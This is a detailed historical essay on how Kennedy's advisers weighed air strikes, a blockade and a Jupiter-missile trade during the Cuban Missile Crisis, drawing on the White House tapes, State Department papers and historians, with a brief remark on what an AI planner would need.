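# How American options and aims changed during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and what an AI planner would have needed to take part

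## The crisis, the people and what had to be decided

The Cuban Missile Crisis was a confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. It lasted thirteen days, from 16 October 1962, when President John F. Kennedy learned of the missiles, to 28 October, when the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would withdraw them. Historians generally regard it as the closest the Cold War came to nuclear war. Kennedy and his advisers at first leaned towards an air attack on the missile sites. Within a week they had chosen a naval blockade instead, and they ended the crisis with a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

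The Americans changed their minds about what to do and, less visibly, about what they wanted from the crisis and what they would give up to get it.

### Soviet missiles and American warnings

Cuba had troubled American governments since Fidel Castro's revolution of 1959. In April 1961 Cuban exiles trained by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) landed at the Bay of Pigs and failed completely, and Castro looked to the Soviet Union for military help. On 29 August 1962 an American U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance plane, photographed sites for anti-aircraft missiles on the island. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the flight, McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, argued to him two days later that these missiles would strengthen Cuba's defences without adding to the direct threat to the American mainland. Surface-to-surface missiles with nuclear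 warheads, however, would probably be unacceptable "on military grounds alone".

Kennedy drew that distinction publicly in his *Statement on Cuba* (1962), which the White House released on 4 September. He listed what the Soviets had sent: anti-aircraft missiles with a range of 25 miles, torpedo boats with short-range missiles, and about 3,500 technicians, some of them still on their way. He said there was no evidence of ground-to-ground missiles, but warned, "Were it to be otherwise, the gravest issues would arise."

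Nine days later, Kennedy went further in *The President's News Conference* (1962). He said the United States would do "whatever must be done" to protect itself and its allies if Cuba became "an offensive military base of significant capacity for the Soviet Union". He also said that nothing yet required or justified an invasion. When a reporter asked at what point the build-up would stop being defensive, he referred to his earlier statement, which mentioned offensive missiles.

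These warnings changed the problem Kennedy faced in October. Bundy had given a military reason for refusing to accept nuclear missiles in Cuba. After 13 September, Kennedy had a second reason to refuse them, because he had publicly said he would.

The Soviet government replied on 11 September, between the two warnings, that its weapons in Cuba were purely defensive. In his television address of 22 October, Kennedy (1962) quoted that assurance and called it false. By then he had evidence from a U-2 flight over Cuba on 14 October, when Major Richard Heyser photographed launch pads for medium-range ballistic missiles (MRBMs), which have a range of about 1,000 nautical miles. They would put at least a third of the continental United States at risk, as James Lindsay writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *JFK Learns That Soviet Missiles Are in Cuba* (2026). By 20 October, the National Security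 Council's *Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (1962) show, CIA officers were also briefing Kennedy on intermediate-range missiles, which could fly about twice as far.

*The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* (Morgan, 2023) reviews six decades of scholarship on why Khrushchev took the risk and puts two motives ahead of the others. The Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from its own soil, and bases in Cuba would double or triple the number of warheads within reach. Khrushchev also believed, more firmly than his own intelligence analysts did, that the Americans meant to invade Cuba. A third motive was his resentment of the American missiles in Turkey, and he spoke of "throwing a hedgehog down Uncle Sam's pants". Morgan ranks this motive lower, but it matters a good deal for how the crisis ended.

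### The Jupiters

The missiles he resented were Jupiters, American intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Fifteen stood in Turkey and thirty in Italy. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, President Eisenhower's government feared that European allies would lose faith in American protection. It offered missiles to the members of NATO, the Western military alliance. Most declined, and only Italy and Turkey took the Jupiters. According to *Turkish-American Relations and the Cuban Missile Crisis, 1957-63* (Seydi, 2010), Eisenhower wanted to strengthen the alliance psychologically as well as militarily; the United States already had many more nuclear warheads than the Soviet Union.

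The Jupiter missiles in Turkey were poor weapons. The historian Barton Bernstein (1980), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, describes a missile that took hours to fire, was inaccurate, and had a skin so thin that a sniper's bullet could disable it. An enemy who struck first would destroy the Jupiters on the ground, so they were useful only for a first strike. Bernstein judged that they were more likely to draw an attack than to deter one. Control over them was also awkward, because Turkey owned the missiles, American troops kept the warheads, and both governments had to approve a launch.

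Although the Jupiters were militarily useless, Turkish leaders wanted them for prestige and as visible proof that the United States stood behind Turkey. The United States therefore could not easily give them up.

Eisenhower's government had completed the agreement with Turkey in October 1959, but no missiles had arrived when Kennedy took office. He could have backed out, and in the spring of 1961 he ordered a review. That June he met Khrushchev in Vienna and came away feeling bullied. Later that month George McGhee, a State Department official, advised against cancelling because doing so after Vienna "might seem a weakness". Bernstein thinks this was probably Kennedy's own reasoning, but he had to infer it because the relevant papers were still secret when he wrote. The Turkish Jupiters became operational in March 1962, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains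 and publishes secret government records. Morgan points out that, by coincidence, Turkish crews took over the first launch site on 22 October, the day Kennedy announced the blockade.

Some of Kennedy's associates later wrote that he had ordered the Jupiters out before the crisis and was dismayed to find them still there. Bernstein found no such order, but did find a memorandum of 23 August 1962 in which Bundy passed on a question from the president to the Defense Department: "What action can be taken to get Jupiter missiles out of Turkey?" Nothing came of it in the next seven weeks. Kennedy had allowed the deployment largely because he did not want to look weak, and the same worry made it hard to remove the missiles in October 1962.

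### The people

Kennedy's advisers met informally from 16 October. On 22 October, Kennedy's *National Security Action Memorandum 196* (1962) made the group the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm, with Kennedy as chairman and twelve other regular members. It first met under that name the next morning.

Eight of the twelve matter throughout. Robert Kennedy was the attorney general and the president's brother. Robert McNamara ran the Defense Department, Dean Rusk ran the State Department, and George Ball was Rusk's deputy. Bundy, the national security adviser, managed the flow of papers and arguments to the president. General Maxwell Taylor was chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the heads of the armed services. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador in Moscow, knew Khrushchev personally. Theodore Sorensen, the president's special counsel, wrote his speeches. The other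 four were Vice President Lyndon Johnson, treasury secretary Douglas Dillon, McNamara's deputy Roswell Gilpatric, and CIA director John McCone.

Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, was not one of the twelve, though he joined some of the discussions. Portside's *The Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2023) describes how he took the lead in proposing that a settlement include the Jupiters. Besides Khrushchev, the important Soviet figure is Anatoly Dobrynin, the ambassador in Washington, with whom Robert Kennedy dealt in private.

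### Aims and options

An aim is a state of affairs that leaders want to bring about, such as a Cuba without Soviet missiles. An option is a course of action they consider for achieving it. Bundy separated the two in his memorandum of 23 August, seven weeks before anyone had seen a missile. He supposed a decision to "eliminate" any installations in Cuba that could launch a nuclear attack, which was the aim, and asked for the pros and cons of three options for carrying it out: a pinpoint attack, a general attack on Cuban forces, and an invasion.

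October was messier, because there were at least six aims in play and no option served them all.

Kennedy's first priority was to remove the missiles. Lindsay writes that he settled on this immediately and treated it as non-negotiable. His second, nearly as important, was to keep American warnings credible, which the September statements had made urgent. Morgan adds that credibility also mattered at home, where Republican critics were calling Kennedy timid over Cuba and congressional elections were due in November.

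The Americans also had to consider Berlin. West Berlin was a Western outpost deep inside communist East Germany, and NATO could not have held it with conventional forces alone. Kennedy and others suspected at first that Khrushchev had put missiles in Cuba to gain leverage over Berlin, and this suspicion shaped the debate. Morgan reports that almost no historians still hold this theory, since Khrushchev never raised Berlin during the crisis. But the Americans had reason to worry whatever his motive for the missiles, because he could have answered an attack on Cuba by moving against the city.

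A fourth aim was to hold the alliance together. Johnson said the Turks might "fear that we were through" and that the United States would not come to their defence. On the evening of 27 October, Kennedy read the ExComm a message about the trouble that trading Cuban for Turkish missiles would cause NATO. The State Department's *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 27* (1962) identifies its author as General Lauris Norstad, the alliance's commander.

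Fifth, everyone wanted to avoid general war, though they differed over how much risk of it to run. Rusk raised the danger on the first day, saying that the United States had to act in a way that gave everybody "a chance to pull away". In his address of 22 October, Kennedy promised not to risk nuclear war unnecessarily but refused to shrink from the risk if it had to be faced.

The sixth aim, the overthrow of Castro, had fewer advocates in these meetings, but the government had been pursuing it since late 1961 through Operation Mongoose, a large covert campaign against his regime. As late as 26 October, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the file, October 26*, McCone told Kennedy about a plan for the political organisation of Cuba after an invasion.

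The ranking of the options depends on which of the six aims one counts. An invasion looks excellent if judged only by the first aim, removing the missiles, because soldiers can inspect every site. A human or AI planner given only that aim would have little reason to prefer a blockade, since stopping ships at sea does not remove missiles already on land. A blockade makes sense only to someone who also wants to avoid war, keep the allies, and leave Khrushchev time to reconsider.

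An aim could also become an option. In August, Kennedy wanted the Jupiter missiles removed from Turkey as an end in itself, or at least wanted their removal studied. By late October, removing them had become a way to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba.

### The thirteen days

In October 2026, Lindsay retraced the crisis day by day in a series for the Council on Foreign Relations that includes *John F. Kennedy Campaigns While the ExComm Debates*, *Eyeball to Eyeball*, *John Scali Has Lunch With a Soviet Spy* and *"Black Saturday" Threatens a Calamity*. The following outline draws on that series and on documents from the time.

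| Date | Leading option | Stated aim | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 October | Air strike on the missile sites | Remove the missiles | Council on Foreign Relations |
| 17 October | Air strike; McCone proposes a warning first | Remove the missiles | State Department |
| 19 October | None settled; advisers divide between strike and blockade | Remove the missiles | Council on Foreign Relations |
| 20 October | Blockade | Halt the build-up, then get the missiles out | National Security Council |
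| 22 October | Blockade, announced as a "quarantine" | Prevent any use of the missiles and secure their withdrawal | Kennedy |
| 24 October | Quarantine in force | Unchanged | Council on Foreign Relations |
| 26 October | Negotiated settlement, after a Soviet approach | Remove the missiles and avoid war | Council on Foreign Relations |
| 27 October | Two offers to Khrushchev, one public and one secret | Remove the missiles without war or an open trade | Council on Foreign Relations |
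| 28 October | Settlement; Khrushchev announces withdrawal | See the withdrawal carried out | Morgan |

Removing the missiles is an aim throughout the table. Most of the changes are in the aims Kennedy pursued alongside it and in what he would give up to achieve it. The quarantine outlasted the thirteen days. *The President's News Conference* (1962) records that Kennedy lifted it on 20 November, only after Khrushchev had agreed to withdraw his bombers from Cuba too.

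For more than two decades, the public version of 27 October left out one of the two offers, the deal over the Jupiters, because the early memoirs hid it. The National Security Archive (2023) recounts that Sorensen admitted in 1989 to altering Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days*, to conceal the deal. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis Just Isn't What It Used to Be*, Blanton (2024) blames both official secrecy and the wish of many participants "to massage the record". Soviet documents later confirmed the deal, and by then historians also had better evidence than any of the memoirs in the tapes President Kennedy had secretly made of his meetings, starting on the first day.

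## What the White House recordings of 16 to 19 October show

### The tapes and their gaps

Kennedy recorded his advisers on a machine in the White House basement, and he switched it on himself. The historians Naftali and Zelikow note in *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962* that about a minute of that evening's session is missing, apparently because someone was changing the reels. The tapes cover only what Kennedy chose to record and what people said after he had left the room while the machine was still running.

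Kennedy knew about the tape, so he may sometimes have been speaking for posterity. His secretary, Evelyn Lincoln, evidently knew too, since she seems to have turned the machine off that evening. The Joint Chiefs very probably did not know, because on 19 October they stayed behind after Kennedy left and swore about the half-measures they feared he would take.

Much of the argument was not recorded. The advisers spent 17 October at the State Department while Kennedy campaigned in Connecticut. He could not record in his living quarters, where he met them on the night of 18 October because reporters might have noticed a late meeting in the West Wing. About two minutes of that day's earlier meeting also remain cut as classified, according to Naftali and Zelikow's *The Presidential Recordings* (2001). The transcripts of what was recorded depend on what the transcriber heard. The foreword to the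 JFK Library's *Cuban Missile Crisis Meetings, October 16, 1962* warns that all transcripts are "imperfect abstracts of spoken conversation" and urges readers to check quotations against the tapes.

### The morning of 16 October

The first meeting began just before noon with the photographs. Kennedy asked whether the missiles were ready to fire, and Sidney Graybeal, a missile analyst, told him they were not. McNamara noticed that the site had no fence. He could not believe the Soviets would leave nuclear warheads unfenced, so he concluded that the warheads were probably elsewhere and that the Americans had at least a little time.

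In the JFK Library's edited transcript of the meeting, Rusk then took it for granted that the base had to go and set out two ways to get rid of it. One was a quick strike without warning. The other was to build up the crisis in public until Khrushchev had to think seriously about giving in. The United States would call on the Organization of American States (OAS), alert the allies, reinforce the south-eastern United States, and send Castro a private message that Moscow was betraying him.

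McNamara insisted that any air strike come before the missiles were operational, because nobody could promise to destroy them all before one was launched. He also insisted that it hit airfields, aircraft and possible warhead stores as well as the missiles. A strike that wide might kill two or three thousand Cubans. Bundy doubted that it should go beyond the missiles, and saw a political advantage in hitting only "the thing that is in fact the cause of action".

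The sharpest disagreement was about whether to warn the Soviets before a strike. Dillon, the treasury secretary, thought a public build-up would force them to commit themselves to retaliation, whereas a sudden strike, with a statement that it was over, might let them back off. Rusk answered that a sudden strike would expose every American ally to great danger without any consultation. Kennedy leaned towards Dillon's view. He said that if he announced an attack four days ahead, the Soviets might announce within three days that the warheads were on the missiles.

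A blockade came up several times that morning, but never as an alternative to bombing. Taylor wanted the navy to stop more missiles from arriving after aircraft had destroyed those already in Cuba. Rusk proposed isolating Cuba but said this would not include a forceful blockade for the moment. Kennedy listed the possible operations, the third of which combined a blockade with a broad air attack. His brother reminded him that he had left out invasion.

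Near the end Kennedy said, "We're certainly going to do number one", meaning a strike on the missiles alone, and left open only whether to go further. Bundy asked whether he had definitely ruled out a political track, and someone, probably Taylor, replied that they would develop both tracks. Kennedy had come very close to a decision in about an hour, and nobody had yet asked aloud how much harm the missiles did.

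### McNamara's three courses

The group met again at half past six. McNamara presented three courses of action that he and his deputy, Gilpatric, had sketched in the 40 minutes before they left the Pentagon.

McNamara called one option the political course, in which the United States would openly approach Castro, Khrushchev and the allies and try to settle the matter by talking. He expected this to fail, and he thought it would also rule out force later because the missiles would become operational during the talks.

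McNamara also described a course between talking and attacking. The United States would announce permanent open surveillance of Cuba, blockade further shipments of offensive weapons, and declare itself ready to attack if Cuba made an offensive move against the United States. Bundy asked, "Attack who?", and McNamara said he meant the Soviet Union. He admitted that the plan had major defects.

The military option began with an air attack on the missiles, which could be extended to airfields and air defences and finally followed by an invasion. McNamara thought that any of these actions would almost certainly bring a Soviet military response somewhere in the world, though he added that acting "may well be worth the price".

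Kennedy heard a blockade proposed as an alternative to bombing on the first day, but he did not take it up. When he numbered his options a little later, he listed a strike on the missiles, a wider strike on aircraft and air defences, and an invasion. He probably left out the blockade because he wanted the missiles gone, and McNamara's version would have left every one of them in Cuba. Under that plan, the United States would have kept more missiles from arriving and threatened terrible punishment if anyone fired those already there.

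### "Not at all"

About half an hour into the evening meeting, Bundy asked a question that had been missing from the discussion. He wanted to know how gravely the missiles changed the strategic balance, setting aside what the government had already said in public. McNamara had asked the Joint Chiefs the same thing that afternoon, and they had answered "Substantially," but his own view was "Not at all."

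Bundy more or less agreed with McNamara. Taylor granted that, viewed coldly, these were a few more missiles aimed at the United States, but he thought they could become an important addition to Soviet striking power, and nobody knew how many would follow. General Marshall Carter, standing in for McCone of the CIA, told Kennedy that the intelligence estimators thought the missiles would not improve the Soviet position. Naftali and Zelikow point out that Carter misreported the estimators' view. In September the estimators had written that such missiles would give the Soviets a considerable military advantage, and had doubted only that Khrushchev would take the risk. Kennedy was therefore weighing the military case without this part of it.

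Kennedy and his advisers gave reasons for not leaving the missiles alone, even if they changed nothing. These reasons revealed aims that had not come out in the morning's talk of targets. Kennedy worried that the Soviets would go on building until an American attack was too risky, and then put pressure on Berlin. Robert Kennedy imagined Castro threatening to fire the missiles if American troops moved into Venezuela. Edwin Martin, the State Department's man for Latin America, thought the direct threat mattered less than the United States being seen to do nothing.

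Kennedy then said he had warned the month before that he would not allow it, and added, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." But having given the warning, he thought the risks would grow if the Soviets ignored it and he did nothing. He conceded that the Soviets could already blow up the United States, and said this was "a political struggle as much as military".

Here Kennedy came close to saying that he had to act because he had promised to, and that he rather wished he hadn't promised. If the missiles had upset the balance of power, the United States would have had to destroy them or get them removed. But if the problem was mostly that the Soviets had defied his warning, another strong response might repair the damage, at least for a time.

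McNamara worked this out aloud after Kennedy had left the Cabinet Room. He did not think there was a military problem. The government had promised to act if Cuba acquired the means to attack the United States, but it had not said that acting meant bombing. He proposed surveillance around the clock, a search of every ship, and an ultimatum to Khrushchev that any sign of a launch would bring a full nuclear strike on the Soviet Union. He called this "a little package" that met the requirement to act.

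The others objected to McNamara's blockade plan. Bundy pointed out that a ship that refused to stop would have to be fired on. Ball wondered whether a blockade might entangle the country more deeply than an attack would. Carter said that to the American people, "action means military action, period". McNamara told them the plan did not look very acceptable, "but wait until you work on the others", and they laughed.

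Kennedy was not there for this discussion. He had heard a few sentences about a blockade during a long briefing on air strikes, but he missed the reasoning for a blockade.

### What follows a strike

That evening McNamara also asked what would happen after an American attack. He said he did not know "what kind of a world we live in" at that point, or how the United States would stop. He asked for the State and Defense Departments to write down the likely consequences of each course of action overnight, including any disagreements between them. Bundy described the task as imagining what the world would be like if the United States acted and if it did not.

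Taylor reported that the Joint Chiefs would rather do nothing than strike the missiles alone, since a small strike would give up surprise and leave Cuban aircraft able to retaliate. Kennedy replied that a larger attack made a larger war more likely. He said the best thing was to be bold if one thought only about Cuba. He was concerned about what a strike might start elsewhere, while the Chiefs were judging it by how well it protected the United States from weapons in Cuba.

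Robert Kennedy asked what would stop the Soviets from rebuilding the sites six months after a strike. Taylor agreed that there was "nothing permanent about it". McNamara said that any limited strike would need a blockade afterwards. Robert Kennedy replied that they would then have to sink Russian ships, and that perhaps the government should get into the war now and take its losses. He also wondered about inventing a pretext, like a new sinking of the *Maine*, the American warship whose loss in Havana harbour helped start the war with Spain in 1898.

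His objection revealed an aim that nobody had stated, which was to keep missiles out of Cuba permanently. An air strike could not do that, and the only options under discussion that could were occupying the island and blockading it. From then on, it was hard to plan a strike without also planning a blockade. The advisers took another two days to seriously consider a blockade without a strike.

### "Well, we did, Mr. President"

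Kennedy kept asking why Khrushchev would send the missiles if they added so little to Soviet strength. He said it was as if the United States had suddenly begun to put a large number of such missiles in Turkey, which would be "goddamn dangerous".

"Well, we did, Mr. President," said Bundy.

Kennedy answered that this had been five years earlier. That was true of the American offer, but the missiles were installed during his own presidency. The slip is odd because he had asked that same morning how many weapons the United States had in Turkey, and in August he had been asking how to get the Jupiters out. Perhaps he had never considered how they looked to the Soviets. Nobody then suggested trading the Jupiters for the missiles in Cuba. Ball suspected that Khrushchev wanted a bargain over Berlin.

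Kennedy was less certain by the end of the evening than he had been at lunchtime. He told the military to be ready for either size of strike by the weekend, but added, "I'm not saying we should do it."

### 18 October: several kinds of blockade

Nobody recorded the discussions of 17 October, when, according to Naftali and Zelikow, the advisers first discussed the case for and against a blockade in detail. The tapes therefore cover the group's discussions only before and after an important part of the change. When Kennedy turned the recorder on again late the next morning, he had a paper on the blockade in front of him.

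That morning, analysts reported what looked like fixed sites for longer-range missiles, and attitudes hardened. McNamara now advised that small air strikes were useless and that the only military action worth considering was a full invasion, provided that Cuba had no working nuclear weapons. When Kennedy asked why the new photographs had changed his recommendation, McNamara said they confirmed that there would always be more targets than anyone knew about. He still held that the missiles did not alter the military balance. He called the problem political and put holding the alliance together first, then Khrushchev's future behaviour, then the American public. Two days earlier he had called it mainly a domestic matter.

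Thompson, who knew Khrushchev best, favored a blockade. He wanted to stop weapons at sea, demand that the Soviets dismantle those already in Cuba, watch the sites constantly, and destroy the missiles if the Soviets armed them. Unlike McNamara's package of the first evening, this proposal was meant to get the missiles out. Thompson doubted that the Soviets would try to break the blockade, and he expected it to lead to talks. He warned that it might still end in fighting, but thought the United States would then be in a better position.

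Others wanted to change the terms of the blockade. Ball argued that a blockade without a declaration of war would be illegal and would anger the allies. Kennedy disliked declaring war because he thought it made no sense to do so and then not invade. Rusk suggested getting authority from the OAS under the Americas' mutual defence treaty. Ball also feared a "slow agony" if work on the sites continued while the navy waited, so he wanted to attach an ultimatum.

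Robert Kennedy pressed that weakness hardest. After the president left, he repeatedly asked McNamara whether the Soviets could keep building behind the blockade. McNamara admitted they could. The Americans would insist that "the danger be removed" without saying that the building had to stop the next day, and then they would talk. Yet when Bundy asked who favoured a blockade without a strike, Thompson, McNamara and Robert Kennedy all said they did.

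### The case against surprise

Two arguments had weakened the case for an air strike by then, and the first was moral. On the first evening, Carter had compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. Ball now developed the comparison, arguing that people expected such behavior from the Soviet Union but not from the United States. He thought it essential to give Khrushchev 24 hours' notice, even if no good came of it. Robert Kennedy, who had been musing about the *Maine* two days before, said that Ball had "a hell of a good point". He added that Americans had talked for 15 years about a Russian first strike and said they would never launch one themselves, and now they were considering one against a small country.

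The other argument against a strike was that it would kill Soviet citizens. McNamara reckoned that at least several hundred would die and that Khrushchev would then have to respond strongly. Thompson thought this was by far the best reason not to strike. This argument is more useful than Ball's for choosing between options, because giving 24 hours' notice might remove the moral objection to a surprise attack but would not necessarily get the Russians off the sites.

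Dillon was not convinced that any approach to Khrushchev would work. He asked what Khrushchev could say that would make the missiles go away, and why anyone would believe him. He thought giving advance notice might help the United States with its allies and with how history judged it, but he saw no other benefit.

Well into Thursday's meeting, Kennedy was still considering air strikes. He sketched a plan to reveal the missiles on Friday afternoon and bomb them on Saturday, so that it would not be another Pearl Harbor. He thought Khrushchev might tolerate an accomplished fact, as the West had tolerated the Soviet suppression of Hungary in 1956. To test the idea, he returned to the comparison with Turkey that had tripped him up on Tuesday, this time using it to guess how Khrushchev might feel. If the Soviets knocked out the missile sites in Turkey in one afternoon, he said, that would be different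 from a Soviet army invading Turkey.

He also stated an aim more plainly than anyone had on the first day. He said they had to act or the alliance would fall apart, and they had to choose the action that "lessens the chances of a nuclear exchange, which obviously is the final failure". At that moment he thought this might be one of the smaller air strikes.

### The first talk of a trade

Early in the meeting, Kennedy imagined sending Khrushchev a message that the United States would take its Jupiter missiles out of Turkey if the Soviets began pulling theirs out of Cuba. He later said this was the only offer that made sense if they wanted to give Khrushchev a way out.

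Nobody was shocked by the offer. Bundy thought it would be just as useful alongside a sudden strike, and doubted that the United States could keep the Turkish base in any case. Sorensen included it in a draft demand. Thompson would not reject it, and suggested replacing the Jupiters with submarine-launched Polaris missiles. Only Rusk objected, because of the form the offer would take. He said a direct exchange of Cuba for Turkey would be "quite serious", although the government had already talked to the Turks about removing the missiles for other reasons.

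McNamara stated the idea most clearly after Kennedy left, when he told the others to consider how each course would end. He said that removing the missiles from Cuba by military action would mean losing at least the American missiles in Turkey and Italy, perhaps to Soviet bombing, and might also split the alliance. The best outcome of a blockade, he said, would be to give up the missiles in Turkey and Italy by agreement and keep the alliance intact.

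The argument is strong if one accepts his forecast, because the Jupiters would be lost with or without bombing, so giving them up was no reason to prefer bombing. He was describing something close to the eventual settlement ten days before it was reached, but as one hopeful possibility among many worse ones.

That evening Kennedy also touched on the other half of the settlement, when the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, came to see him. Gromyko insisted that Soviet help to Cuba was purely defensive, and Kennedy did not reveal what he knew. According to Naftali and Zelikow's summary of the State Department's record, Kennedy told Gromyko that he had no intention of invading Cuba and would have been glad to assure Khrushchev of this if Khrushchev had asked, but that the arms shipments since July had changed the situation.

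### Kennedy's dictation

Shortly after his unrecorded night meeting broke up, Kennedy went to the Oval Office, turned on the recorder and dictated a summary. He said opinion had "obviously switched" during the day from a first strike to a blockade. The group had agreed to begin the blockade on Sunday night by stopping further offensive weapons, and to tighten it as needed. He was anxious not to announce a state of war, because he wanted people to understand that the blockade was limited and had a limited purpose.

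Kennedy also noted who had disagreed. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, favoured striking the missile sites. Bundy now opposed any action, because he expected the Soviets to answer it in Berlin and the allies to blame the United States. Everyone else thought doing nothing would cast doubt on American promises over Berlin and leave Kennedy facing a crisis there within months, with a large Soviet arsenal in Cuba.

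The dictation is valuable because Kennedy made it within hours and had nobody there to persuade, but it is still one man's account. He said that Robert Lovett, a former defence secretary, was not convinced that any action was desirable. Two years later, after going back to his notes of the same conversation, Lovett recalled urging a blockade as the first step. Kennedy either misheard him or oversimplified in summarising a long day. Opinion had clearly shifted, since several people had declared for a blockade on tape that afternoon, but the dictation does not reliably show how firmly each man held his view.

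### Berlin and the Joint Chiefs

Kennedy met the Joint Chiefs the next morning, 19 October. They wanted a massive air strike without warning. Before they could argue for it, he explained how he saw the problem, starting with Berlin.

Kennedy told the Joint Chiefs that if the United States did nothing, the Soviets would have a missile base and American prestige would suffer. If it attacked Cuba, the Soviets would have an excuse to take Berlin, and Europeans would blame "the trigger-happy Americans who lost Berlin". His only remaining alternative would then be to fire nuclear weapons. If it blockaded Cuba, the Soviets could blockade Berlin and say that the Americans had started it. He found none of these options satisfactory. If not for Berlin and the allies, he said, the answer would be quite easy.

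Taylor replied that American strength in Berlin rested on other people's belief that the United States would respond, so failing to respond in Cuba would endanger Berlin as well. Kennedy agreed at once and said, "Now the question is: What kind of response?" General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, was sure it should be a military attack. He argued that a blockade would let the Soviets hide their missiles and would lead gradually to war on bad terms, and he called it "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich". He did not expect any reprisal if the Americans struck hard and told Khrushchev that they would fight for Berlin.

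LeMay and Kennedy both wanted to save Berlin and keep American promises believable, but they disagreed about how Khrushchev would respond to a strike on Cuba. LeMay thought that Khrushchev backed down when faced with strength, and cited the unopposed American landing in Lebanon in 1958. Kennedy thought that no Soviet leader could watch Americans kill a lot of Russians and do nothing, any more than he himself could ignore the missiles. Kennedy never ordered the strike, so the tapes can't show who was right. But LeMay was asking him to risk nuclear war on one prediction of Khrushchev's behavior, three days after the whole group had learned how badly it had misjudged him over Cuba.

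General David Shoup of the Marines repeated a point McNamara had been making all week, that the Soviet Union had long had far more weapons than these aimed at the United States, and the Americans had not attacked it. Kennedy agreed that the Cuban deployment "does add to the danger but doesn't create it". Naftali and Zelikow's transcript is missing several minutes here because of outside noise, and another 48 seconds remain classified, but Kennedy's closing explanation is audible. He said the argument for the blockade was that it might avoid escalation to nuclear war.

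After Kennedy left, some of the generals stayed behind. Earle Wheeler, the Army's chief, said he thought the president really wanted a blockade, and LeMay complained that Kennedy equated Cuba with Berlin.

Kennedy had not quite settled the matter. Bundy had changed his mind again overnight, from doing nothing to a surprise air strike, and had told Kennedy so. Bundy later recorded that Kennedy asked him to keep the air strike option open until he returned from a campaign trip to Ohio and Illinois. They spoke in the few minutes before Kennedy's helicopter left. Kennedy also asked his brother to pull the group together.

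## What minutes and speech drafts show about the choice of a blockade

Kennedy's advisers met at the State Department on 17 October and for part of the 18th, and resumed their argument there on the 19th while he was away campaigning. Nobody taped these meetings, so historians know them only from option drafts, scribbled notes, memoranda for the file and one long record by a government lawyer. The drafts contain details that speakers in the Cabinet Room could leave out, because anyone writing a plan for a blockade had to decide who would tell the allies, on which day, and what the ships were there to achieve.

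### Options on paper

The drafting began on the first day, when Sorensen listed questions that anyone proposing an armed attack should be able to answer (*Paper prepared by Sorensen, October 16*). He first asked how many Soviet missiles were already aimed at the United States and how much one more site would add.

The State Department's *First State Strategic Paper, undated* then set out every course officials could think of, from buying Castro off to invading. They believed that international law allowed a blockade only after a formal declaration of war, and that the allies and the Soviets would react to a declaration much as they would to an attack. They also thought it "certain" that the Soviets would not respect a blockade. They expected Moscow to send escorts and the US Navy to end up fighting Soviet warships or submarines. If both beliefs were right, a blockade carried most of the danger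 of an air strike without removing the missiles. By 20 October most of the advisers had abandoned both beliefs.

On 17 October Kennedy's advisers still disagreed widely about how to respond. In *Memorandum for Discussion*, McCone (1962) proposed giving Khrushchev and Castro 24 hours to start removing the missiles, anti-aircraft batteries, bombers and best fighters. If they refused, he favoured a massive strike. *Gilpatric's handwritten notes of meeting, October 17* gives a different preferred course, which was to send letters of protest, then declare war and blockade all ships bound for Cuba. In a second memorandum, McCone noted an assertion that, according to intelligence reports, a blockade would bring Castro down in four months. McCone, who ran the CIA, added, "I have seen no such estimate."

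The State Department's *Standing Committee Paper, undated*, which seems to date from about 18 October, set out a fuller blockade plan. Over five days, the United States would move from sending Khrushchev and Castro private messages to a declaration of war by Congress, with a chance for the two men to find a way out at each step. The plan now allowed that the Soviets might not try to break the blockade. Its maximum objective was "the bringing down of Castro", and its minimum was to keep further offensive weapons out of Cuba. Neither objective was to remove the missiles already there, which everyone had taken to be the goal since Tuesday morning.

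The companion paper, the State Department's *Standing Committee Paper, undated* on a strike of 50 sorties (flights by single aircraft), had the opposite fault. The strike would hit the missiles directly, but the plan rested on the hope that Khrushchev would treat it as no more important than his own shooting down of a U-2 in 1960, and that Castro, with his air force intact, would not hit back at Miami or Cape Canaveral. A bigger strike would also hit the aircraft, but the State Department's *Standing Committee Paper, October 18* assumed that an attack on that scale would almost inevitably grow into an invasion.

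By the next morning, in *Memorandum from McCone to USIB members, October 19*, McCone told the heads of the intelligence agencies that there was a "probable decision" for a limited blockade. He wrote that the main argument for it was that the United States could tighten or relax it as events required. He also warned that the advisers were by no means unanimous.

### The two groups of 19 October

The fullest account of that Friday is by Leonard Meeker, a State Department lawyer, in Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962). The meeting began with legal questions. Nicholas Katzenbach, Robert Kennedy's deputy, thought the president needed no declaration of war and could rely on self-defence. Meeker agreed that declaring war would do harm, but he wanted the OAS to authorise a blockade under the Americas' defence treaty, which required the votes of two-thirds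 of the members. Martin was confident of 14 votes immediately and hoped for up to 19, while Robert Kennedy worried about asking and losing the vote. The lawyers' case for a blockade without a declaration of war at least removed one reason for thinking it no safer than an attack.

The group then disagreed over whether to choose a blockade or an air strike. One man recalled that they had tentatively agreed on a blockade the night before, and Taylor quickly said that he had not. Bundy, who again favoured a strike, said it would take out the missiles in "a clean surgical operation", whereas a blockade would not remove them. Acheson wanted a showdown with Khrushchev as soon as possible. Dillon and McCone also favoured a strike, McNamara wanted a blockade, and Ball admitted that he was wavering. Taylor insisted that choosing a blockade meant giving up a strike, because a strike was feasible for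 only a few more days, before the missiles became operational.

Robert Kennedy repeated his objection to a sneak attack and added that he wanted an action that left the Soviets some room to pull back. Meeker then asked who would govern Cuba after an air strike, and whether the United States might be worse off than before if it was still Castro. After a pause, Martin said that Castro might fall in the aftermath, and others thought an invasion might have to follow. McNamara had raised much the same problem on Tuesday evening, and the supporters of a strike still had no good answer.

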